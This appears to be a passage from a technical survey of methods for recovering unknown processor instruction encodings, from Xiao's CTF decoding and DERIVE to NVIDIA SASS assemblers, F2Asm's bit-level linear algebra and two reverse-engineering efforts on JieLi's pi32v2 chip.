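In the ARM version of OpenVPN, the program identified the call instruction correctly but the return instruction incorrectly. The call occurs about 1,600 times, and about 1,200 of those calls have no return just before their destination. If every operand leads to an instruction, the score is (2 × 400 + 1,600) / 4,800 = 0.50, close to the reported 0.478. The no-operation instruction often fills the space before a function in this file, so it scored higher than the real return. Pettersen and Morrison suggest excluding instructions that occur several times in a row.

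The original MIPS version of cURL has only about 40 calls with an address in the instruction and about 200 returns, too few for the return to make the list of candidates. The method worked after Pettersen and Morrison recompiled cURL with settings that produce more calls of this kind, but an analyst with firmware for a secret chip cannot do that. The x86-64 file failed because the program is written for instructions of a fixed width. A rare pattern can also score highly by chance, since C is then small, so the user has to check how often a candidate occurs.

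The program also needed a good deal of information besides the bytes. Pettersen and Morrison took the opcode lengths, the address of the first instruction and other settings from standard file-inspection tools and the architectures' documentation. They also adjusted for MIPS and ARM storing call addresses divided by four. Some of these settings could be found by trial and error. When they tried 17 instruction lengths on each of four files, the correct length had the highest score every time. The opcode length was harder to determine, because the top bits of an address rarely vary and so look much like part of the opcode.

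For the call graph, they used a Chip8 game of about 1,000 bytes. Chip8 is a simple instruction set with 16-bit instructions. The resulting graph matched one drawn by hand from the source code, except that the program merged the first five functions into one. The program recognises a function only if something calls it. They had also developed the method on Chip8, so this result demonstrates the method but does not test it independently.

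### A program for an invented processor

People can get much further than these programs if the file is helpful. At Teaser Dragon CTF 2019, a hacking contest run by the Polish team Dragon Sector, contestants received a text adventure game in machine code for a processor that the organisers had invented. They could play the game on a server, but they had no manual, disassembler or emulator. The organisers told them only that the machine had four general-purpose registers, 1 KiB of data memory and 32 KiB of instruction memory, and that the program came from punched cards. To win, a player had to defeat about 20 enemies without using the game's "cheat" option. In *CPU Adventure*, Robert Xiao (2019) recounts how his team, the only one to solve the task, wrote two nearly complete disassemblers in less than ten hours.

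The team first had to find the size of the machine's basic unit, its equivalent of a byte. The file was a long line of ones and zeros, and Xiao resized a text window until the digits lined up in columns, at a width of 20. He then searched for the longest repeated string and found a block of 425 bits that occurred twice, 885 bits apart. The largest common factor of 20 and 885 is 5, so he settled on five-bit units. He had to assume only that programs contain repetition.

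The team next tried to decode the text. Because of the punched cards, they tried old five-bit character codes. One of these, the Baudot code used by teleprinters, turned the repeated block into a sentence about a dragon guarding a bottle. Roughly the first 20,000 bits remained gibberish and everything after them was readable, so the team inferred that the first part was code and the rest was data. For this step they relied on the story in the task description and on knowledge of computing history.

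Xiao wrote each five-bit unit of the code as one character, from 0 to 9 and then a to v. The code had no regular spacing, so the instructions had to vary in length. He spent about an hour splitting the code wherever a sequence recurred and comparing the pieces. In one place he found p5f3r9c and in another p5f39c, which suggested that r was a complete instruction, one instruction ended with 5f3 and another began with 9c. He worked out how many operand units several opcodes had this way, without knowing what any of them did.

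The first instruction Xiao understood was the call. The most common instruction starting with p was p5f3, and it always came after instructions starting with f0, f1 and f2, as in f0k f13 f28 p5f3. The unit after f2 was always between 4 and 8. An address in 32 KiB of memory takes 15 bits, or three units, so Xiao guessed that the three instructions supplied an address, with the most significant unit last. Reading 8, 3, k as a base-32 number gives 8,308, and the text "SELECT AN OPTION" is at that position in the file. The other addresses also pointed exactly to the starts of strings. So p5f3 had to call a function that printed text, p had to be the call instruction, and f0, f1 and f2 probably loaded constants into three of the four registers.

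Xiao then wrote a disassembler that inserted each printed string into the listing, which made conditional jumps and arithmetic much easier to guess. The instructions 9c11 and then qad0 came before the code that prints "GO SOUTH". The options for north, east and west had 9c21, 9c41 and 9c81 in the same position as 9c11. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 each have a single binary digit set, so 9c looked like a bitwise AND that tests one bit for each direction, and qa looked like a jump that skips the text if the result is zero. The operand d0, read with its least significant unit first, is 13, the length of the four instructions that print the string. The team later identified the memory loads and stores from the code for the player's drinks, and found that the last 1 in 9c41 is an address in data memory, not a constant.

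None of the decoding steps that Xiao describes depended on the server, although he had played the game briefly and knew roughly what the program did. The team needed the server for the function that generates random numbers, which uses instructions that occur nowhere else in the program and that they never worked out. They could see that the function reads its state from three units of memory, or 15 bits, so its output had to repeat after at most 32,768 steps. Two team members sent the "shield" command 100,000 times and found that the enemy's hits and misses repeated every 32,767 steps. They could then use 40 turns behind the shield to find the current position in the sequence, and attack only when the enemy would miss.

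*Predicting weak RNGs* (2019) describes how another player beat the game after the contest without decoding any instructions. The player recorded sequences of 200 hits and misses and trained a small neural network to predict what came next. The network's error fell almost to zero, but the player still defeated at most two dragons because they had overlooked that the hero's attacks also used the random numbers. The player's bot then predicted the next two outcomes and attacked only when the hero would hit and the dragon would miss, and it defeated all 20 dragons without losing health. A running copy of a program can therefore be enough to predict its behaviour, even when its instruction set is entirely unknown.

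### Why bytes do not fix meanings

Xiao's team had to draw on much more than the bytes, because swapping the meanings of processor A's opcodes 2 and 3 leaves the bytes of its programs unchanged. The same goes for any two opcodes with the same operand layout. Byte frequencies, autocorrelations and call scores are all computed from these bytes, so they can't be used to tell which assignment of meanings is correct.

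Bayes' rule shows where the missing information has to come from:

P(M | b) / P(M′ | b) = [P(b | M) / P(b | M′)] × [P(M) / P(M′)]

P(b | M) is the probability that people and compilers making software for a machine with table M would produce this particular file. It depends on what programmers want and how compilers work, neither of which is in the file. The last factor depends on what processor designers usually do.

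Chernov and Troshina's heuristics are mostly assumptions of this kind. The two researchers assume that the last instruction in the code section is a return, and they identify the unconditional jump by assuming that execution starts at a fixed address. To find loads and stores, they look for pairs of instructions that copy a value from one place in memory to another. They study arithmetic and logic operations together with the associated conditional jumps.

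Such assumptions can make an analyst very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a program for the imaginary processor A contains 300 instructions with opcode 3 and 100 with opcode 2, and the analyst knows that one opcode adds a constant and the other subtracts it. If the analyst assumes that programs add three times as often as they subtract and treats the instructions as independent, the odds that opcode 3 means addition are 3²⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁹⁵ to 1. But if the compiler usually makes loops count down to zero, opcode 3 may well mean subtraction.

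Instructions in real programs depend on one another. Calls lead to the starts of functions, addresses point to strings, and tests come before the jumps that depend on them. Most wrong tables would turn a long program into nonsense, so a long enough program might leave only one plausible table. This argument largely holds for calls, jumps and addresses, because the file contains both the pointer and the place it points to. Xiao's decoding of the call supports it. It is logically possible that p is an addition whose operands match the starts of functions by accident, but no sensible analyst would take that seriously. The only assumption needed is that the program isn't full of extraordinary coincidences.

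Bytes alone are much weaker evidence for the finer points of semantics. A loop that counts from 0 to 10 runs the same way whether the processor compares signed or unsigned numbers, and whether an overflowing addition wraps round or stops at the maximum. Even a million such loops would not reveal which behaviour the processor uses. Rare instructions are also hard to work out because they have little context, however long the program is. When Xiao turned from the instructions to the logic of the game, the team still had not worked out the random-number code or the condition for a jump encoded as qc.

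More code also doesn't correct a false assumption. In the ARM version of OpenVPN, the no-operation instruction ranked above the return instruction because it came before functions more often. Another megabyte from the same compiler would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain. To settle such cases, the analyst would need evidence from outside the file, such as a chip on which they can change an instruction and watch the effect.

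The English text in the contest file was unusually good outside evidence because it gave the analysts names for what the code was doing. Firmware for a motor controller may contain hardly any such text. Without the words "GO SOUTH", the team might still have discovered that 9c11 tests a bit and that the next instruction skips a function call if the bit is zero, but they would have had no reason to think the bit stood for a direction.

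## How are encodings recovered when a disassembler exists but an assembler does not?

Xiao's team had to guess what each instruction did from the way a game used it. A disassembler supplies the text of each instruction, so one only has to find which bits produce which part of the text. Researchers had already automated the reverse task, which uses an assembler instead.

### Learning encodings from an assembler

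Hsieh, Engler and Back (2001), in *Reverse-Engineering Instruction Encodings*, describe DERIVE, a program that gives an assembler chosen lines of text and compares the output bits. They tested it on well-known instruction sets. They wanted to spare programmers the tedious, error-prone job of copying field positions out of manuals by hand.

The user gives DERIVE the name of each instruction and specifies whether each operand is a register, a constant, or a label, which marks a place in the program that a jump can go to. To locate a register field, DERIVE tries every register in one position and keeps the rest of the line fixed. For the AND instruction of SPARC, a processor family once common in workstations, the first four results for the last operand are:

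| Text | Machine word (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|
| and %g7, %g6, %g0 | 8009C006 |
| and %g7, %g6, %g1 | 8209C006 |
| and %g7, %g6, %g2 | 8409C006 |
| and %g7, %g6, %g3 | 8609C006 |

Only the first byte changes, and it goes up by two each time. Across all 32 registers, only bits 25 to 29 change, counting from 0 at the right, so these five bits hold the last operand. Once DERIVE has located every operand this way, the remaining bits belong to the opcode.

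A 32-bit constant has more than four billion possible values, too many to try, so DERIVE tries longer and longer constants until the assembler rejects one. For each length, it then picks two constants that both start with a 1 and differ in all the remaining bits. For the imaginary processor A, these could be 10100101 (165) and 11011010 (218). The instructions that add them to R10 are encoded as 0x3AA5 and 0x3ADA, which differ in exactly the lowest seven bits. DERIVE adds the eighth bit by assuming that the field has no gaps, so it needs only two words instead of 256. It also compares the stored value with the requested one, which reveals simple transformations such as dropping zeros from the end of a jump distance.

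DERIVE places two identical jump instructions one after the other, both aimed at the same label. If their encodings are the same, the instructions store the label's address. If the encodings differ, the instructions store the distance to the label.

DERIVE solved the MIPS, SPARC, PowerPC and Alpha instruction sets completely, in 2.5 to 6.3 minutes each. ARM took about 43 minutes and x86 about four hours, and a few instructions in each remained unsolved. The method is fast because it solves for one operand at a time, which works only if the encoding of one operand doesn't depend on the value of another. This isn't true of some ARM instructions, so DERIVE had to try every combination of registers for them. It also could not handle constants whose bits are split across separate parts of the instruction. Users had to supply the less obvious transformations from an operand's value to its encoding,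 such as x86's use of the logarithm of a scale factor instead of the factor.

An assembler's output can also be wrong. The GNU assembler often accepted constants too large for their fields, and on MIPS it silently cut the top bits off absolute addresses longer than 28 bits. DERIVE therefore checks that each new constant produces a different word, rather than relying on error messages alone. Hsieh and colleagues also found apparent errors in the Alpha manual and a MIPS textbook.

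An assembler can only encode instructions that the user can already name, and if several encodings share one line of text, it may never produce some of them. With a disassembler, the researcher chooses the bits and can come across instructions nobody had listed. But the disassembler's text may leave out some of the bits, as Gai found with NVIDIA's disassembler.

### NVIDIA's missing assembler

NVIDIA distributes two free programs, cuobjdump and nvdisasm, that print the output of its compiler, nvcc, as SASS text, but it offers no program that turns the text back into machine code. A sample listing for a Volta-generation chip in NVIDIA's documentation shows the addition "IADD3 R9, R2, R5, RZ" next to a 128-bit word, half of which is 0000000502097210. The pairs of digits 05, 02 and 09 are the three numbered registers in reverse order. Another line loads R5 from the address in R4, and its word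 contains 0000000004057381, with 04 and 05 in the same places as 02 and 09. These two lines are enough to make a good guess at where two of the register fields are.

A complete assembler needs the same knowledge for every operand, constant and modifier (a suffix such as .AND or .OR that selects a variant of the operation). Some programmers wanted an assembler because they could sometimes outperform nvcc by choosing registers and ordering instructions themselves. Others wanted to change compiled programs, for example to clear sensitive data from registers before a program ends.

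An assembler written for one generation of chips seldom worked for the next. According to Hayes and colleagues, the first Kepler chips kept every encoding from Fermi and only added instructions. Later Kepler chips let each thread use up to 256 registers instead of 64. A register number then needed eight bits instead of six, so every instruction got a new encoding, although the assembly text looked much the same. Maxwell brought another new instruction set, which Pascal shared, and Volta doubled instruction length from 64 to 128 bits.

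Outsiders responded with a series of unofficial assemblers. Hou, Lai and Mikushin wrote asfermi for Fermi in 2011, and Gray wrote MaxAs for Maxwell in 2014. TuringAs, named after the Turing generation, and CuAssembler followed. In between, Zhang and colleagues decoded the Kepler instructions they needed for fast matrix multiplication, and Jia and colleagues decoded instructions for Volta. Hayes and colleagues point out that each of these earlier efforts covered a single generation, or even a single application. In *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression*, Ma and He (2026) similarly complain that community tools, including CuAssembler, cover useful parts of the encoding but handle operand types, modifiers and changes between generations case by case.

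### Changing one bit and asking again

Hayes and colleagues wanted a method that would carry over from one generation to the next. They compiled 31 programs from NVIDIA's samples and the Rodinia benchmark suite, then used cuobjdump to disassemble each machine word. They treated instructions with the same name but different operand types as separate operations, so adding two registers was distinct from adding a register and a constant.

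Their analyser initially treats all 64 bits of an operation's first example as part of the opcode. If a bit has a different value in a later example of the same operation, it can't be part of the opcode, so the analyser removes it. The analyser finds the bits for each modifier in the same way, by comparing only instructions that have the modifier.

To locate an operand, the analyser searches the instruction word for the operand's value in binary. For example, the first operand of one FFMA (multiply-and-add) instruction is R9, and 9 is 1001 in binary. The analyser looks for 1001 at every position in the word and records the widest field, including any leading zeros, that would still hold exactly 9. It then does the same for a second FFMA whose first operand is R5, or 101 in binary.

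| Field starts at | Widest match for R9 | Widest match for R5 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit 2 | 10 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| bit 19 | 5 bits | none | nothing |
| bit 59 | 4 bits | none | nothing |

The second example ruled out the matches at bits 19 and 59, which were coincidences. At bit 2, the first example allowed a ten-bit field only because bits 10 and 11 happened to be zero. In the second example, bit 10 was 1, so a field that included it would no longer hold 5. This leaves the eight bits from bit 2 to bit 9, which is the correct field and just enough for 256 registers.

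The recorded width can only shrink, so it is an upper limit. If bit 10 had been zero in every FFMA in the 31 programs, the analyser would have kept too wide a field, and the assembler might have overwritten a bit belonging to another operand. The search also fails if the word stores an operand in a different form than the text does. Jumps have this problem because the text usually gives the destination address, while the word stores the distance to it. Negative constants can cause it too, since some instructions store the negative number directly and others store a positive number and set a separate sign bit. Hayes and colleagues had to handle both cases specially.

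Compiled programs don't contain enough variety to narrow every field, so Hayes and colleagues made more examples. Their program takes one word for each known operation and makes copies, each with one bit flipped. It writes these copies into an executable file, runs cuobjdump again, and passes the new pairs of words and text to the analyser. As with processor A, the part of the text that changes shows what the bit belongs to. If .AND becomes .OR, for example, the bit belongs to the modifier. If a flip produces a new operation, the program flips that operation's bits too. It repeats this until the results stop changing.

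The disassembler sometimes crashed on an unexpected word and printed nothing, even for the valid words in the same file. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by leaving most of the opcode bits unchanged. They acknowledge that disassembling the altered words one at a time, so that a crash would lose only one result, might have produced a more complete set, but they judged it unnecessary because their faster version already reproduced every program they had tried. As a result, an operation that no sample program uses may stay undiscovered if it differs from the known ones in the bits they left unchanged.

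Their software writes the source code of an assembler from the finished records, with one block for each operation. The assembler prints an error message if its input contains a modifier that the analyser never recorded. The method worked for Fermi, Kepler, Maxwell and Pascal. The work on Volta was still unfinished in 2019, although Hayes and colleagues expected similar methods to work there. Gai's F2Asm later replaced this kind of search with linear algebra.

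They tested the assemblers with a round trip. The assembler converts the text of a program back into machine code, which should match the original exactly, so one wrong bit counts as a failure. They don't report how many programs or instructions they tested for each generation. Their published script runs the test automatically for only one version of Kepler, and it uses the same programs from which it learned the encodings. Success therefore shows that the records are consistent with those programs. It is weaker evidence that the assembler can handle handwritten instructions that nvcc never produces, although writing such instructions is one of the main reasons for having an assembler. The disassembler's text also didn't help with the control bits, which cuobjdump prints on these chips mostly as bare numbers.

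### Reading the description inside the disassembler

Flipping bits uses only the disassembler's inputs and outputs. But a disassembler must contain the encoding rules in some form, and nvdisasm contains them as text. While processing a file, it expands a description of the instruction set written in what Ma and He call the Shader Instruction Description Language. A developer who uses the name 0xD0GF00D captured this text and published it as DocumentSASS.

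The text is hard to use directly because NVIDIA wrote it for a program to read. For each form of an instruction, one part lists the variables that appear in the SASS text, another gives the permitted values of each variable, and a third assigns variables, constants or table entries to groups of bits. The reader has to combine all three, and the names of the bit groups can be misleading. In the description of FFMA, for example, the suffix .RZ, which selects a rounding mode, is a value of the variable "rnd", but its bits are in a group named "stride".

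In September 2026, Ma and He published a program that resolves these references and produces a regular table for each instruction form. They did this because they wanted to design shorter encodings for NVIDIA's instructions, and for that they needed to know exactly which fields each form uses. For Blackwell, a recent generation, the table has 975 forms. Each instruction takes 128 bits, divided as follows:

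| Part of a Blackwell instruction | Bits |
|---|---|
| Operands and modifiers | 75 |
| Control bits | 22 |
| Opcode | 13 |
| Unused | 14 |
| Predicate guard (a condition for running the instruction) | 4 |

The table also shows why guessing from a few examples would be slow. A typical form has three modifiers and four register or predicate operands, and there are 388 modifier types in all.

To check their reading of the text, Ma and He compiled 866 benchmarks for the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations and decoded every instruction in two ways. One program decoded the bits using the new table. The other derived the field values from the text that nvdisasm printed. The two programs agreed on the names of all 3.78 million instructions and on all 30 million values of the fields that both could decode.

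This is much stronger evidence than a list of programs that reassemble correctly, but it covers less than the totals suggest, because compiled programs use the same instructions over and over. The Blackwell benchmarks contained 1.32 million instructions but only 354 of the 975 forms, or 36%. For the other three generations, the share was between 25% and 30%. Ma and He explain that many of the missing forms control graphics hardware, for which nvcc does not generate code. More benchmarks of the same kind would probably add few new forms. A better test of the remaining 621 would be to build instruction words for them from the table and run nvdisasm on those, much as Hayes and colleagues did with words whose bits they had flipped.

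The unused forms are still likely to be mostly right, because they come from the same NVIDIA description and went through the same conversion. A method that learns only from examples could not recover them. But both the description and the text come from nvdisasm, so their agreement shows only that Ma and He understood the disassembler correctly. If nvdisasm were wrong about a field, the two programs would agree on the wrong value, no matter how many forms were compared.

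### Two recoveries of the pi32v2

JieLi, a Chinese chip maker, sells Bluetooth chips with a processor called pi32v2. It publishes no manual for the instruction set, but its free development tools include a version of objdump, a common disassembler. In 2026 two security firms reported using it to recover the encodings. Damien Cauquil of Quarkslab worked by hand, while Aznarez and Borgogno of Faraday Security used ordinary code and language models.

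Cauquil wanted to read the firmware of a 12-euro smartwatch that displayed its wearer's heart rate and blood pressure, though he could find no sensors for either. Andrey Grigoryev had already documented part of the instruction set and published a Ghidra module with 80 instructions, but most of the firmware remained unreadable. A Quarkslab blog post from March 2026 describes how the team tried to build JieLi's sample application. The build failed but left behind a file containing the compiled library functions, which objdump could disassemble.

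JieLi's objdump prints instructions as algebra, such as "r0 = r0 + r1", instead of short names. In *Rétro-ingénierie d’un micrologiciel pour architecture Pi32v2*, Cauquil (2026) extracted 2,806 versions of the 48-bit instruction that puts a constant in a register. He combined them with a bitwise AND, which leaves a 1 only where every version has a 1. For registers r0 to r15, the first 16 bits run from FFC0 to FFCF, so their AND is FFC0, or 1111 1111 1100 0000.

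The last four bits hold the register number, but an AND alone can't show this, because it gives 0 both for bits that change and for bits that are always 0. The instruction that puts a constant in the stack pointer, a special register, starts with FFEE, or 1111 1111 1110 1110. It has a 1 in all ten places where FFC0 does, so a decoder that checked only the ones would confuse the two instructions. Cauquil avoided this mistake by treating all of the first 12 bits as fixed, including the two zeros, and DERIVE avoids it by also recording which bits change.

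Constants were often harder to decode than registers because their values don't always appear in the instruction word. The 16-bit instruction "r7 = 131" is 001 00011 0110 0 111. The last three bits are the register number, 7, but the only field left for the constant, 00011, holds 3. Cauquil concluded that this operation adds 128 to the stored number, so five bits cover the values from 128 to 159.

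It took him several hours to understand the constant in "r7 = r1 + 0x2300". The second half of this instruction is 0001 11 010 0001100. The first four bits stand for r1, and the last seven are part of the constant. The processor puts a 1 in front of those seven to get 10001100, or 0x8C. The bits 11 then shift it left eight places, and 010 shifts it back right two places, which gives 0x2300. (The article's formula has six places instead of two, which would give 0x230.) A search for the operand's value, like the one for FFMA, would have found nothing here.

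Cauquil needed about four weeks to analyse almost all the instructions and added 218 to Grigoryev's 80. Some remain uncertain because the algebraic notation doesn't always show the order in which the processor carries out operations, and because it was sometimes hard to find the bits that separate one instruction from similar ones. Flipping single bits and running objdump again might have settled some of these cases. The team decided against using a language model to speed up the work because they expected correcting its mistakes to take more time than it saved.

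The watch provided a check that did not depend on objdump. In the decompiled firmware, Cauquil found a function that multiplies by 6364136223846793005, a constant from the random-number generator of a widely used C library. The heart-rate code adds 65 to a random number from 0 to 15, so the result always lies between 65 and 80, which are the lowest and highest values the watch displays. A badly wrong decoding would be very unlikely to produce these matches. But the check covers only the instructions in a few functions, and Quarkslab warns that the module may still get the effects of some unusual instructions wrong.

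Aznarez and Borgogno came to the same processor through an electronic cigarette with a touchscreen. Their pipeline takes a disassembly listing and produces a processor description for Ghidra in six stages:

1. Ordinary code groups instructions that seem to share an encoding and compares them bit by bit.
2. A language model reads the text of each group and labels the operands, for example one destination register and two sources.
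3. Ordinary code finds the bits for each operand. To locate a register field, it compares instructions that use register 5 with others that use registers 11 and 19. A model helps only if the result is ambiguous.
4. The pipeline adds the result to a growing description of the instruction set and flags opcodes that conflict with earlier ones.
5. A supervisor accepts the result, repeats a stage or asks a person for help.
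6. The pipeline writes the Ghidra description, compiles it, and corrects it until the compiler reports no errors.

Aznarez and Borgogno at first used language models in every stage. The models were good at working out what an instruction meant but often put a field in the wrong position, even when given the evidence, so the researchers moved the numerical work to ordinary code. DERIVE had solved that part of the problem without language models years earlier, as had Hayes and colleagues. The new part is using language models to read the text. DERIVE's user had to write a description for this step, and Hayes and colleagues had to write a parser.

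On a MIPS program with known correct answers, the pipeline recovered about 98% of the instructions, and about 91% of the work needed no calls to a model. For the pi32v2, the pipeline took about two and a half hours and $25 of computing to produce a module that let Ghidra turn the firmware into functions and readable code.

These figures come from a company that sells security services and ends the article by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Aznarez and Borgogno don't explain what counts as a recovered instruction, and the 98% comes from a single program. MIPS is also an easy test for a language model, which was probably trained on MIPS manuals, though only a small share of the work needed a model, which limits how much this could help. The article gives no accuracy figure for the pi32v2 itself, and a processor description can compile and load but still put a register field in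 the wrong place. Aznarez and Borgogno do present the tool as a proof of concept, and they have published its code.

Their claim that the chip had "no tooling at all" is wrong, since Grigoryev's module dates from 2022. Comparing their two and a half hours with Cauquil's four weeks is also misleading, because the shorter time excludes building the pipeline, and Cauquil also worked out in detail what the instructions do. A fair comparison would need an error rate for both modules.

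The two projects show that JieLi's objdump reveals enough to recover much of the instruction set. Aznarez and Borgogno also regard them as confirmation that their results are real, but the projects would only confirm each other's encodings if somebody compared the two modules instruction by instruction, and Aznarez and Borgogno don't report such a comparison. Both projects have published their code, so anyone with a pi32v2 firmware file could run the two modules on it and count the disagreements. Even then, an error in objdump could go unnoticed, because both modules might reproduce it.

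## Why can NVIDIA encodings be learned exactly with linear algebra?

The analyser that Hayes and colleagues built could record a field as wider than it was, and their assembler might then overwrite part of another operand. In 2026 Gai, an independent researcher, published F2Asm, an assembler designed to avoid such silent errors. It learns from the original 128-bit words paired with the SASS text that nvdisasm prints for them, and treats the encoding as a system of equations over single bits. F2Asm produces the word for a new instruction only if the examples determine it, and otherwise reports the instruction as unsupported.

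### Arithmetic on single bits

The equations use a number system called F₂, which has only the numbers 0 and 1. Multiplication works as usual, and so does addition, except that 1 + 1 = 0. Addition is therefore the same as exclusive OR (XOR, written ⊕). Any number added to itself gives 0, so subtraction is the same as addition. We add two strings of bits column by column, without carrying.

The imaginary processor A encodes "add 37 to R10" as 0x3A25. The opcode contributes 0x3000. The register number, 1010 in binary, contributes 0x0800 and 0x0200, and the constant, 100101 in binary, contributes 0x0020, 0x0004 and 0x0001:

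0x3000 ⊕ 0x0800 ⊕ 0x0200 ⊕ 0x0020 ⊕ 0x0004 ⊕ 0x0001 = 0x3A25

Each 1 in an operand contributes the same bits to the word, whatever the other operands are. The encoding is therefore affine, meaning that the word is a constant, here 0x3000, plus a fixed contribution from each input bit that equals 1.

Affine functions let us predict words we have never seen. Suppose we know only that 0x3A25 adds 37 to R10, 0x3A24 adds 36 to R10, and 0x3B25 adds 37 to R11. The first two words differ by 0x0001, so 0x0001 is the effect of changing 37 to 36. Applying the same change to the third word gives 0x3B24, which does add 36 to R11. We didn't need to know which bits held the register or the opcode.

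Many of the complications in real encodings are also affine. Examples are dropping the last bit of an even jump distance, splitting a constant into two pieces and inverting a bit. In each case, changing an input bit always changes the same output bits, if any. Ordinary subtraction is not affine, because it involves borrowing. If the text gives a jump's destination and the word stores the distance, changing one bit of the destination may change one or several bits of the distance, depending on where the jump is. A program that learns affine functions has to do this subtraction separately.

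A single affine function also can't cover a whole instruction set, because different operations can put their operands in different places. F2Asm therefore learns a separate function, or map, for each combination of operation, operand types and modifiers.

The way NVIDIA's software builds instructions helps explain why these maps should be affine. *SASS Instruction Encoding* is an unofficial analysis of ptxas, the NVIDIA program that produces the machine code. It describes one 216-byte routine that inserts a value into a group of bits, and finds 18,347 places in ptxas that call it. Inserting values at fixed positions is affine. The code before each call could still transform a value in a non-affine way, so only the paired data can show whether the whole map is affine.

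### From SASS text to equations

Gai's main example is HMMA, an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, A and B, adds a third, C, and stores the result in D. In the example, D is in R4, A in R68, B in R72 and C also in R4.

F2Asm first extracts the instruction's form, HMMA_R_R_R_R, which records the operation and that it has four register operands. Next it collects the modifiers. They specify the matrix size and the number formats, and a mark on R68 lets the hardware keep that operand for later instructions. The form and the modifiers together select the map. The remaining values are 7, 4, 68, 72 and 4. The 7 stands for the condition "always true", which nvdisasm leaves out of the text.

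To build the map's input, F2Asm writes each value as 64 bits and puts a single 1 in front, which gives 1 + 5 × 64 = 321 bits. Gai calls this a feature vector, but its entries are just the bits of the numbers in the text and have nothing to do with the features of a neural network. If φ is this input and y is the instruction word, the equation is

y = φW

where W is an unknown table with 321 rows of 128 bits. Multiplying by W means taking the rows at the positions where φ has a 1 and XORing them. The leading 1 always selects the first row, which is the constant term. In the HMMA example φ has ten 1s, so y is the XOR of ten rows. F2Asm sets 17 control bits in y to zero before training and handles them separately.

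Gai checked whether one map per form and set of modifiers would be enough. F2Asm first also splits instructions by the signs of their values, by special values such as "always true", and by which operands are equal, like the two R4s here. It then merges groups whose equations are compatible. In an encoder for five Blackwell targets, one map was enough for 4,396 of the 4,397 combinations of form and modifiers. The exception was a version of DEPBAR, an instruction that waits for earlier operations to finish, which needed five maps.

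### Solving them one row at a time

F2Asm solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding equations together to remove unknowns. It stores a basis, which is a set of input vectors that can be XORed together to form every input seen so far, with no vector being an XOR of others in the set. It stores the matching output with each vector, and whenever it XORs two inputs, it also XORs their outputs. This means it never has to calculate W in full.

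It processes each new observation as follows:

1. It XORs stored rows into the observation to cancel as many of the input's 1s as it can.
2. If the input still contains a 1, the observation adds a dimension. F2Asm stores what is left as a new row. The highest remaining 1 becomes the row's pivot, and F2Asm clears that position in the older rows.
3. If the input and output are both all zeros, the observation is redundant, and F2Asm discards it.
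4. If the input is all zeros but the output is not, the same input would need two different words. F2Asm reports a contradiction.

Gai demonstrates this with four-bit inputs and eight-bit outputs, leaving out the leading 1:

| Observation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | 10011111 |
| 2 | 1000 | 10100101 |
| 3 | 1010 | 01100110 |
| 4 | 0110 | 11111001 |

F2Asm stores the first observation unchanged, with its leftmost bit as the pivot. The second also starts with a 1, so F2Asm XORs the first row into it. This leaves the input 0100 and the output 00111010, which become the second row. F2Asm then uses the second row to clear the second bit of the first, which becomes 1000 with the output 10100101. XORing this row into the third observation leaves 0010 and 11000011. The basis now has three rows:

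| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 10100101 |
| 0100 | 00111010 |
| 0010 | 11000011 |

The fourth input, 0110, is the XOR of the last two rows, and its output is the XOR of their outputs, so F2Asm discards it. If the output had been 11111000, one bit would have been left over and F2Asm would have reported a contradiction.

The basis can now encode inputs that were not among the four. The query 1110 is the XOR of all three rows, so its encoding is

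10100101 ⊕ 00111010 ⊕ 11000011 = 01011100

For the query 1001, XORing in the first row leaves 0001, which no row can cancel. None of the observations had a 1 in the last position, so F2Asm can't determine how that bit affects the output and rejects the query.

The HMMA map works the same way on a larger scale. Sixteen observations produced 16 rows, and five of these combine to give the example's input. XORing the outputs of those five rows and adding the control bits gives the finished instruction. Its first five bytes are 3C 72 04 44 48, and the last three of these are the register numbers 4, 68 and 72 in hexadecimal.

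Every real input starts with a 1, so only XORs of an odd number of observations can be instructions. Sixteen rows therefore cover at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different sets of operand values. Each of the 16 observations added a dimension, so none was redundant, and none tested whether this map was affine, because any 16 independent observations fit some affine function. The assumption that it is affine is supported by other maps, where it held when checked against redundant observations.

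### What the contradictions revealed

When Gai first trained F2Asm on Blackwell code, it reported 5,830 contradictions in about 25.1 million observations, or roughly one in 4,300. The contradictions came from the text, and three corrections removed all of them. They could otherwise have meant that the encoding was not affine.

The first correction concerned QNaN, a marker for an undefined floating-point result. Many bit patterns count as a QNaN, and the text did not preserve which one an instruction contained, so F2Asm now recovers the exact pattern from the original word. The second correction was to the parser, which had to distinguish RZ and URZ, the symbolic names for registers that always contain zero, from the literal register names R255 and UR63. The third was to WARPSYNC, which synchronises groups of threads. Its target depends on the instruction's own address, so F2Asm has to convert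 the target before training.

A contradiction is a much more useful error signal than a low accuracy score because it involves a specific instruction that a person can examine. But it doesn't identify which observation is wrong, and it can only appear when an observation is redundant. If nvdisasm printed the wrong text for an instruction that added a new dimension, F2Asm would store the error, which would go undetected until a later example contradicted it.

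Some information is missing from the text. In a Rubin library, nvdisasm omitted the modifier .PHASE1 from a WARPSYNC instruction, although bit 18 of the word encodes it. F2Asm restores the modifier before training, so the instruction goes to a different map. For one kind of DEPBAR, the text omits two bits whose purpose Gai doesn't know. F2Asm leaves these bits out of the equations and copies them from the original program when it rebuilds the file, but a new DEPBAR written by hand would have no original to copy from.

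The method also depends on errors being rare and having causes that someone can fix. Each of the 128 output bits is a parity function, indicating whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) explains that Gaussian elimination can learn a parity function of n bits from about n correct examples. But researchers widely believe that the problem becomes intractable, even for quantum computers, if each answer has a small fixed chance of being wrong. Some cryptography relies on this assumption.

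*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows why elimination fails. If a quarter of the answers are wrong at random, the XOR of s answers is wrong with probability

1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1)

For one answer this is 25%. For five it is 48.4%, and for 16 it is 49.999%, almost the same as tossing a coin. The QNaN problem was different because it affected particular instructions for a particular reason. Once Gai had corrected it, the remaining equations were exact.

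### Exact reconstruction and new code

Gai trained F2Asm on 3,225 CUBIN files, which contain GPU machine code, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. In a round-trip test of every file, F2Asm reproduced all 3.41 billion bytes of executable code exactly.

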